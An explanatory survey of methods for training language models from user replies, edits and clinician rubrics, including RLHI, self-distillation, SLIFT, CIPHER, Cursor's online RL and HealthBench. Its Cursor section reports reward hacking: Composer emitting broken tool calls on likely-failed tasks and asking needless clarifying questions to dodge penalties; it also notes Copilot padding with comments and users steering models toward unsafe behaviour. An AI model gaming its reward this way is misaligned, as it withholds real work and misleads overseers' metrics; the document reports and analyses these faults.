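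Users rarely praise an answer, probably because satisfied users simply leave. Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise the chatbot for complying when it should have refused. In the LMSYS data, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules. The researchers used the KTO method to train models to favour praised answers and avoid criticised ones, with mixed results. The more promising methods therefore use what users say is wrong with an answer.

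### Rewriting the answer the user complained about

Jin and colleagues propose a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). It starts with an answer and a user's reply that contains feedback, such as a request for numbers and statistics. A language model reads both and rewrites the answer. It is instructed not to make the answer much longer unless the user wants that, not to mention the feedback, and to follow safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. The rewrite and the original become a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better.

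The method for learning from written criticism of summaries, described above, also had a model revise its own output, but trained only on the revisions. RLHI also trains on the original answer, as an example of what to avoid. When the researchers fine-tuned on the rewrites alone, the results were worse.

In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% short ones. RLHI therefore has a language model read each user's messages and write a persona, a list of up to five points about how that person likes the chatbot to respond. The developer includes this persona in the prompt while training the chatbot on the pairs by direct preference optimisation. The chatbot can learn, for example, to include statistics only when the persona lists a liking for them. When a user comes back, the developer can put that user's current persona in the prompt.

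Many of the pairs are bad, so RLHI filters them. It drops a pair if a reward model, which also takes the persona into account, scores the rewrite below the original. It also drops pairs in which the original answer was short or scored very badly, and pairs with a large gap between the two scores. Short answers and large gaps often come from unclear requests. Training raised the model's score on the researchers' main test by 23.4 percentage points with this filtering and by 2.5 points without it.

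The training data came from 1,268 WildChat users. Training on the same amount of data from only ten users worked less well. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B, the model they were training, write new answers. But the users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers, so a complaint that an essay was too short may be paired with a Llama essay that was long enough.

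### What the replies added

For the main test, Jin and colleagues held back recent conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 compared each model's answer with ChatGPT's original answer and judged which better suited the user's persona, which better followed the request, and which the user would prefer overall. The figures below show how often each model beat ChatGPT.

| Model | Suits the persona | Follows the request | Overall |
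|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Trained on answers regenerated without the reply | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| The same, with the persona in the prompt | 54.6% | 40.4% | 47.3% |
| Trained on rewrites that used the reply | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, with the persona in the prompt | 62.5% | 44.5% | 54.9% |

For the model in the second row, Llama wrote a new answer without seeing the original or the user's reply, and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. This raised the overall figure by 13.8 points, and using the replies raised it by a further 5.7. Most of the improvement therefore came from generating new answers, filtering them and training on the pairs, which a developer could do without reading any complaints. Using the replies helped most with personalisation, where it added 7.9 points once the persona was in the prompt.

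Training on the replies made almost no difference on two standard tests of general requests. The model trained on them scored 35.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 51.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 34.7% and 50.0 for the model trained without them.

The researchers also tried a version for requests where the user didn't reply to the answer. Llama generated 64 answers to each request, a reward model scored them based on the user's persona, and the best and worst became a training pair. The model trained on these pairs beat ChatGPT 51.3% of the time overall and 52.5% with a persona in the prompt, which is close to the result for rewrites.

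The WildChat users didn't rate any of these answers. The researchers recruited ten people to compare 50 pairs of answers each, and they preferred the model trained on rewrites over the original Llama 72.6% of the time. But like OpenAI's labellers, these people had to guess what the user would have liked.

Jin and colleagues simulated the replies in the reasoning experiment because no public dataset contained real people correcting a model's reasoning on hard problems. They used 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems in which human annotators had already marked the wrong steps. Software turned these marks into replies such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", and the model rewrote its solutions. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users gave no answers or corrections, which is realistic, but they always identified the faulty step,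 which real users may not do. The researchers also don't report what happens when the model rewrites its solutions without being told where the mistake is, so it's unclear how much the replies contributed.

### Comparing the answer with and without the reply

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that relies on the fact that a language model, given a user's complaint about its answer, can often generate a better one. Unlike RLHI, the method doesn't need a rewrite, a reward model or a persona.

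The procedure runs the same model twice over the answer that it already gave. On the first pass, the model sees only the conversation up to that point. On the second, the prompt also contains the user's later reply, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. The model writes nothing new on either pass. It only works out how probable each piece of the old answer is, and the two probabilities give a score for that piece:

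$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th piece of the answer, usually a word or part of one, $y_{<i}$ is everything before it, $x$ is the conversation and $o$ is the user's reply. The score is positive if the piece looks better in light of the reply and negative if it looks worse, and training makes the piece more or less probable accordingly.

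In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show how the scores work.

| Piece of the answer | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
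| water | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.11 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the penalty applies to the comma, because the answer should have ended before it. Once the comma is there, "water" is a natural continuation whether or not the user complains later, so its score hardly changes. Training makes a comma after "YES" less likely, which leaves more probability for ending the answer there. A thumbs-down would have marked the whole answer as bad, including the "YES".

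The researchers call this self-distillation. Distillation normally means training one model to imitate another, usually a stronger one. Here the teacher is the model when it is given the user's reply, and the same model without the reply learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

### Reading a complaint as an instruction

Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the method. Under assumptions that they describe as idealised, raising these scores amounts to maximising how satisfied the user is, although nobody measures satisfaction. One of the assumptions is that the model updates its view of the answer according to Bayes' rule, which implies

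$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x, o)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \frac{p(o \mid x, y)}{p(o \mid x)}.$$

The right-hand side compares how likely the reply is after this answer with how likely it is on average. Taken literally, this would reward the wrong answers. A user is far more likely to reply "I said YES or NO only" after a full-sentence answer than after a one-word answer, so a model that treated the complaint purely as evidence of what came before it would make the full-sentence answer more probable.

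The method depends on the model treating the reply as an instruction, which the wording of the prompt encourages. Luo and colleagues instead trained a model to treat a comment as a description of the response that followed, and its accuracy in mathematics fell sharply when its input began with harsh criticism. Self-distillation would probably fail on a model trained this way.

It also depends on how well the model understands what the user meant, and the results suggest that the model's size affects this. The researchers trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on about 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing signs of feedback. They also trained the larger model on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen at random.

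| Test | 4B before | 4B after | 8B before | 8B after | 8B after, random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

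The larger model improved on every test. The smaller one made the biggest single gain, on general requests, but its score on maths and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models get a weaker or less stable signal from users' replies. Two versions of another model, Olmo 3, gained less than two points on every test.

The improvement didn't come from copying the answers in the data, which ChatGPT had written. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen model directly on those answers halved its score on general requests, from 37.9 to 18.9.

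Selecting conversations helped, but the method worked fairly well without it. In a small set of examples, the researchers found that the scores for an answer stay close to zero when the user's next message is unrelated to it, such as when a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks for 27 times 4. This would explain why the random conversations, many of which contain no feedback, did little harm.

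### Learning while people use the model

Self-distillation can also update a model during use, after each reply or small batch of replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. One wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners, and said so briefly after each answer. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model changed its style to match.

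In a further experiment, the model learned three compatible preferences one after another and retained the earlier ones. This is useful because a person's complaints build up over months, and losing the earlier corrections would annoy them.

The simulated users made this easier than real ones would, because their instructions limited them to commenting on the preference in question. Real users may change the subject or ask for something new. The same language model also simulated the users and judged the results, so the training may have taught the Qwen models to give answers that the judge scores highly.

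### Helpful on one test, harmful on another

Both methods assume that it helps to know what the user said, not just that the user was unhappy. Liu and colleagues tested this directly. They collected answers that had drawn negative replies and had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each, one based on the user's request alone and the other based on the request, the original answer and the reply. They then fine-tuned two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on one set or the other.

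The results were tested on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written by researchers, and on 500 WildBench questions, which come from real users and are longer and harder. GPT-4 scored the answers, using a different scale for each benchmark.

| Source of the conversations and model trained | MT-Bench, reply not used | MT-Bench, reply used | WildBench, reply not used | WildBench, reply used |
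|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Compared with training that ignored the users' replies, using them raised the MT-Bench score in three cases out of four and left it almost unchanged in the other. On WildBench, using the replies lowered the score every time, in one case by nearly 20 points. Some of these trained models still scored higher than the original models, because GPT-4o-mini writes better answers than Vicuna or Mistral.

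One possible reason is that a user's reply often adds a requirement that wasn't in the original request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. If the training data pairs the rewritten, vegan recipe with the original request, the model learns to respond to "give me a pasta recipe" with a vegan one. WildBench's questions tend to spell out what the user wants, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

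This is overgeneralisation, as with the remark about emojis in emails to the boss, but it is harder to avoid here because the user never stated a rule. RLHI's persona might help in the pasta case, since it could record that this user is vegan, but this experiment's training data had no personas.

A comparison of the new answers fits this explanation. Given only the original request, a reward model preferred the version that used the user's reply over the one that didn't in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When its input also included the reply, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. So the rewriting did take users' wishes into account, but the reward model still preferred the result less than half the time.

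### Do judges overlook the corrections?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think that results like these show a weakness in the judges and that the replies are more useful than they seem. They had two models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revise faulty answers with or without the user's feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the feedback and checked whether each revision had addressed it.

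In 1,000 cases from real conversations, the larger model fixed the fault 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it 53% of the time with the feedback and 26% without it. But when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback, it more often chose the one made without it. For the larger model, it chose that revision in 55% of cases and the one made with feedback in 33%, and the rest were ties.

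The researchers then looked only at cases where, according to their check, the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault and the other revision had not. There were 215 of these for the larger model, and the judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of them.

If this is right, it affects much of the research described here, because developers often use a language model or reward model to decide whether training worked. It would also affect RLHI's filter, which discards a rewrite when the reward model scores it below the original. The filter could therefore discard good corrections that the reward model wrongly scores lower.

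### Testing that explanation

The figures from real conversations are weaker evidence than they appear. The automatic check tests whether a revision followed the feedback, so a model that has read the feedback does better than one that has to guess. The pairwise judge instead assesses whether the revision is a good response to the original conversation, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. In the pasta case, only the vegan recipe would pass the check, but a judge who hadn't seen the feedback would have no reason to prefer it.

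Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried to remove personal requests by having Gemini 3 Flash keep only feedback that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86% of its decisions in a sample, so some personal requests probably remained.

The check also agreed poorly with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 on 63 real cases. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. For example, if the check and the annotator each said "fixed" 80% of the time, they would agree on 68% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on about 76%. Kappa can be low partly because one verdict is much more common than the other, but the check is still a weak basis for deciding which of two answers was really corrected, and the 34% figure depends on that decision.

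The researchers' second dataset is more convincing. They took answers to 500 hard questions, mostly on programming and mathematics, and had a model insert one error into each. In one answer, the model removed the condition that limited a database command to deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. A model also wrote a short reply, as if from a user, explaining how to fix the error. Since the researchers knew what each error was, the check could look for that specific error, and its kappa with human annotators was 0.81.

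Feedback helped here as well, raising the share of errors the larger model fixed from 86.3% to 95.6%. Even a reply that said only "wrong" raised the share by about 3 percentage points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller one.

In 205 cases, the larger model fixed the error only when it had the feedback. The judge preferred the corrected answer in 55% of these cases and the faulty one in 39%, and rated the rest as ties. When the two answers were identical except for the error, the same judge chose the original over the faulty version at least 96% of the time. So it could detect these kinds of error, but it often missed them when the answers also differed in wording and layout. Revisions made without feedback changed style more often and content less often, which may have helped them win.

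These 205 cases are unusual because the larger model had failed to find the error by itself. The smaller model left many easier errors uncorrected, and the judge chose the corrected answer in 81% of the smaller model's cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that a language model judges worst on problems it would also have failed to fix. This weakness matters to developers because those are the cases in which a person's reply is most valuable.

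The judge therefore does overlook corrections, at least of small errors in technical answers. It is less clear that this explains what Liu and colleagues found. Their reward model showed no preference for answers that used feedback, even when the feedback was included in its input. Their WildBench scores came from trained models answering new questions, so there was no particular correction for the judge to overlook. GPT-4 was also the judge on MT-Bench, where using the replies mostly helped, so a general bias against feedback would not by itself explain why the two tests gave different results.

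Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured revisions and did not train any models. They expect their findings to hold for training, but a reply that is very useful for fixing one answer can still teach the model something wrong about the next. The difference between their data and that of Liu and colleagues may matter more than the difference in judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the feedback that applied to everyone, 47.9% of what they had extracted, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on negative feedback without removing the personal requests. If a similar share of that data was personal, about half of the rewrites would have taught the models to give everyone what one person wanted.

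### Which replies should change the model for everyone

A developer could discard personal feedback, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did, but a single reply may contain both personal feedback and feedback that applies to everyone. A user might write, "The date is wrong, and can you explain it with a cooking analogy? Also write me a poem about rain." The correction should change the model's answers for everyone, the cooking analogy suits some people, and the poem is a new task.

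*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes SLIFT, a method that splits a user's reply into parts and treats them separately. A language model labels each part. A part is a "Fix" if it asks for something an answer must have to do everything the original request required, such as a correct date. It is a "Spec" if it asks for something that some fully satisfactory answers have and others don't, such as an analogy. Anything unrelated, contradictory or too vague to act on is "Null", and the model being trained doesn't learn from it.

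The Fix parts change the model's default behaviour through self-distillation. The method trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original model as it is. Its loss has two terms, each a KL divergence between the new model and another version:

$$\text{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{fix}}\bigr) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\bigl(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}}\bigr)$$

The first term moves the new model towards what the original would have written if it had read the Fix parts. The second keeps it close to what the original would have written without them, to prevent unrelated changes. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

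The Spec parts train a second set of parameters. In use, the first version of the model writes an answer, and the second reads the request and the answer and decides whether the answer is worth refining. If it is, the second version writes a short note on what to change, and the first revises the answer once. An analogy can then appear where it seems likely to help, without becoming the default.

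Li and colleagues report strong results on two benchmarks, one of which uses simulated feedback. The method depends heavily on the language model that sorts the replies. If that model wrongly classifies a vegan recipe as a requirement for any good answer about pasta, the mistake becomes part of the trained model's default behaviour. The second version also receives only the request and the answer, so it can't identify a vegan user unless the conversation includes that information. RLHI's persona contains that kind of information, and a developer could in principle use both methods.

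Confident but false corrections are a harder problem. If a user insists that a correct date is wrong, the reply looks like a real correction, and a model that doesn't know the date may accept it. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method alone can't distinguish well-meant replies from attempts to manipulate the model, and that users could steer it towards unsafe behaviour over many conversations. They suggest, but have not tested, adding principles to the prompt the model uses when reading a reply, so that it can reject some of what users ask for.

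## Writers and programmers editing what the model produced

Someone who gets a stiff email draft from a chatbot can complain about it, or can fix it and send it. Fixing it leaves a record of both the model's draft and the version the person was willing to use. A developer with both doesn't need another model to predict what a better answer would look like.

People also make these edits for their own purposes, so the developer pays nothing for them and the editor has a reason to get them right. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about machine translation in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. An editor writes a second translation and intends it to be better than the first, whereas a labeller only picks one of two. But an edit, like a labeller's choice, doesn't include the reason for it.

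### A written description of one person's taste

An early system for learning from edits left the model itself unchanged. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a framework called PRELUDE and an algorithm for it called CIPHER. Both are meant to reduce the work users put into fixing drafts. The researchers measure that work by edit distance, the smallest number of words or word fragments someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text.

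Suppose the model drafts "Dear Priya, I am writing to say the report is late" and the user changes it to "Hi Priya, the report is late". Counted in whole words, the edit distance is 6, from one replacement and five deletions. CIPHER prompts a language model to infer a preference that would explain the edit, perhaps "informal, straight to the point", and stores it with a numerical representation of the document. For the next email, it finds the most similar earlier documents, merges the preferences stored with them into one description and adds that to the prompt. If the new draft begins "Hi Tom, the budget is attached" and the user sends it unchanged, the edit distance is 0.

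Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing a user whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. Compared with a system that learned nothing, CIPHER cut the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. Matching the description to the document was essential for summaries, where two methods that learned a single description for every document needed at least 20% more editing than the system that learned nothing. In a test with three people, they left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited, compared with 77% when the model had been given the preferences. The researchers told these people which preferences to apply, so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER learns people's own preferences.

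CIPHER changes the prompt and not the parameters, so it doesn't update the model. Gao and colleagues chose this design because fine-tuning a model for each of millions of users would be expensive and might undo the behaviour that safety tests had checked. A user can also read the description and correct it.

Edit distance measures the effort of an edit, not its importance. Deleting "not" from "do not take with food" reverses the instruction but has an edit distance of 1, while the change to Priya's email has a distance of 6.

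### Training on the edits

Later work does change the parameters. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that one edit can supply three kinds of training data. The edited text can be the correct output for fine-tuning, the draft and the edited text can form a preference pair, and the edit distance between them can be a penalty for reinforcement learning to reduce. The researchers analysed all three mathematically, but left the third out of their experiments because it was hard to implement.

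People often stop editing when a text is good enough, which weakens fine-tuning on edited text. If a user fixes the greeting and leaves two other faults, the model learns to reproduce those faults. In the researchers' analysis, if a user has at least a 20% chance of turning any draft into the ideal text, fine-tuning is only guaranteed to close a fifth of the gap between the model's answers and the ideal, however many edits the developer collects. A preference pair records only that the edited text is better than the draft, which is still true when the edit is incomplete.

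To test this, Misra and colleagues trained a small Llama model on edits by two kinds of simulated user. Thorough users applied all their preferences to each draft, and partial users applied only some. A thorough user then edited the trained model's answers. The figures are the average edit distance divided by answer length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
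|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, fine-tuning helped a lot with summaries when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. DPO worked better with partial edits, but on thoroughly edited summaries it made the model worse than before training. Combining the two losses worked best for summaries, but for emails it was no better than DPO, and clearly worse when the edits were partial. A developer would therefore have to test the options on each task. The models trained with DPO also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring.

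### Edits by professional writers and translators

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to edit more than 1,000 paragraphs written by three language models. The writers agreed on recurring faults, such as clichés and unnecessary exposition. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the same researchers used such edits to train reward models for writing quality. These reached 74% accuracy on 4,729 comparisons of texts, while most leading language models did little better than chance. Nine experienced writers then compared AI revisions of the same draft, and their choices matched the reward model's ranking 66% of the time. The researchers used the reward model to select revisions but didn't train a writing model with it.

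Translation companies have much larger collections, because professional translators routinely correct machine output. The software company SAP's dictionary lists 27 German translations of "transfer", for uses such as handing over goods and forwarding a phone call. Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, collected 123,518 cases in which the machine had used one dictionary term and the translator had replaced it with another. Before training, their model chose the translator's term 36.1% of the time. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning the model to imitate the edited translations, which raised this to 53.7%. Further training that included a preference loss and extra weight on the terms themselves raised it to 56.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was not trained on the edits, chose the translator's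 term 43.5% of the time, and 37.1% when its prompt included the dictionary's options. Translators differ in which terms they use, so some of the remaining mismatches may be acceptable choices.

Imitation works less well once the model is better than the one whose drafts people edited. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Amazon's English-to-Hindi translation. The company's translators had corrected the output of older systems and kept much of the old wording. The edited text was closer to the old draft than to a newer model's translation in 55.3% of cases, and closer to the newer model's in 23.7%. Fine-tuning the newer model on these edits raised the share of translations that passed all seven of Amazon's quality checks by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO made no real difference.

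The old edits still held useful information, because the translators had fixed faults of style that the newer model shared. Dhaipule and colleagues' loss uses the contrast between draft and edit without treating the edit as a model to copy:

$$\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b \mid x)}{\pi(y_b \mid x)}\right)$$

$r_w$ measures how much more probable training has made the edited translation, and $r_l$ measures the same for the old draft. The first term pushes the edited translation's probability down, and the second pushes the old draft's down further. The third term applies only if the newer model's own translation, $y_b$, becomes less probable than it was before training. In the full method, $r_w$ and $r_l$ also include a measure of how far the model's predictions have shifted at each word fragment.

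This raised the pass rate by 14.9 points when a language model checked the translations and by 13.8 when professional translators did. The gains were in style and fluency, but fewer translations passed the accuracy check. For Turkish, the gain was 4.6 points, and no human checked the results. The researchers also scored each model by how similar its output was to the old edits. Simple fine-tuning scored best on that measure and their own method scored among the worst, so a company that tested new models against its archive of edits could easily choose the wrong one.

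### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, collects new feedback for each new version so that it doesn't have to rely on old feedback. Its users are experts in code, but they don't need to know anything about training. They keep, change or delete what the model writes, and complain when it does something they don't like.

The company started with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

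$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. Cursor says the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

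*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process at Cursor for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Cursor releases a version to users, collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of text and code) from their interactions with it, and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates all the model's parameters and tests the new version. If the tests show no serious decline, Cursor releases that version and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, so the rewards apply to answers from nearly the same model that is being trained. With older data, training could keep reinforcing a behaviour after it had stopped helping.

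Cursor compared the results in an A/B test of Composer 1.5. These are the company's own figures.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits remain in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time users wait for a response | −10.3% |

The improvements are modest, and Cursor gives no starting values, sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders can't judge how certain the results are. User feedback supplements Composer's main training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a large set of simulated coding tasks, with extra rewards for qualities such as coding style and communication.

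### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned two ways to avoid negative rewards without writing better code. The first involved tool calls, the fixed-format instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls from the training data, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt is worth −0.6 on average, while a broken call is worth 0. Composer therefore learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

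In the other reward hack, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so asking a question let it escape the penalty for a bad one. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function discouraged excessive questions, and the share of responses that contained edits fell sharply. The company noticed this through monitoring and adjusted the reward function until the rate stabilised, but doesn't say what it changed. A separate test in the technical report covers the opposite fault, editing code when the user has only asked a question.

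Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and object when the model doesn't help. If the reward captures what users want, they write, a higher reward means a better model. In both of these cases, however, the reward didn't capture what users wanted, and engineers had to find and fix the fault.

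### What acceptance fails to show

GitHub had a related problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Programmers will accept almost any correct closing bracket, but it saves them only one keystroke. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code, and reports a 20% increase with a newer model. Rewarding length can encourage padding, however. An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions filled with comments, so the company had to add a penalty for unnecessary comments.

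Counting only the code that remains is an improvement, since it excludes code that the user accepts and then deletes. But a user may also keep a flawed suggestion because fixing it is more work than living with it. For example, a model might write an email-checking function that wrongly rejects any address with a plus sign. The programmer might notice but leave it, thinking that few customers have such addresses. The function would earn the same reward as a flawless one, so a model trained on many such cases could learn to write code that is just good enough not to be worth fixing. CIPHER has the same problem, because it counts an unedited draft as satisfactory.

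Users also keep flaws they haven't noticed. Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit, but a security hole may go undiscovered for months. Code reviews, failed tests and bug reports would give better evidence, but waiting for them conflicts with the need for fresh data. At one version every five hours, a bug found after a month could come from a model Cursor has since replaced more than 140 times.

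Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent but clearer as models take on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours, because people will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. They will also have much more code to read before they decide whether to keep it.

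## Clinicians writing scoring criteria for medical answers

A parent who asks a chatbot about a feverish baby usually can't tell whether the answer is safe, so the parent's reactions are weak evidence of its medical quality. Doctors can tell, but they don't have time to read every answer a model writes during training. They can instead write a rubric for each question in advance, which is a list of weighted criteria, in ordinary language, for what a good answer should contain. An LLM judge can then check any number of answers against the rubric.

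HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical answers against criteria written by physicians. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medical models, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, or about 185 per physician, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the physicians came from 60 countries. Language models generated most of the conversations, so the physicians were mostly writing criteria for invented patients.

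### From criteria to a score

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which used HealthBench's criteria to check Google's AI summaries of medical searches, counted a large subset of the criteria: 28,962 about content to include and 12,218 about content to avoid.

The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the points available:

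$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Only criteria with positive points count towards the points available. Suppose a parent writes, "My baby has a fever." The criteria and answers below are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says plainly that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C or more needs urgent medical care | +10 | Met | Not met |
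| Asks for the baby's age and temperature | +6 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to keep the baby hydrated | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | Not met | Met |

Answer A is two sentences long and earns 16 of the 20 available points, a score of 0.80. Answer B is a page of advice on home care. It earns 10 points but loses 8 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, so it scores 0.10. The judge needs no information about the danger, because the doctor accounted for it when writing the criterion. Unlike a general principle, which a member of the public could also write, these criteria apply to only one question, but they can be used to score any answer to it.

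The doctor also has to weight the criteria, here making the urgent warning count two and a half times as much as the advice on hydration. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes deriving criteria from medical guidelines, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for its weights and no formal link between its criteria and the medical evidence. The criteria themselves may be sounder than this suggests. *Position* (2026), which argues that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria of a related test, HealthBench Professional, with published guidelines. It set aside 150 on matters such as formatting, then found support for 881 of the remaining 985 and a contradiction for 28. A language model did the matching, with some manual checks, and the comparison didn't cover the weights.

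HealthBench is a test that developers can use to compare two versions of a model or find questions that a model answers badly. The model's parameters change only if someone uses these criteria, or similar ones, in training.

### Where doctors disagree

To test the judge, OpenAI had physicians grade models' answers on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer directs people to emergency care clearly enough, and compared the judge's grades with theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, and that the judge agreed with physicians in the same range. The judge could therefore stand in for a physician about as well as another physician could.

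Borgohain and Mariathas studied 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians to find out why physicians disagree. In each case, physicians judged whether an answer in a conversation met a criterion, and they split on 22.5% of cases. They would often agree even by chance, because 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two physicians who said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on 65% of cases.

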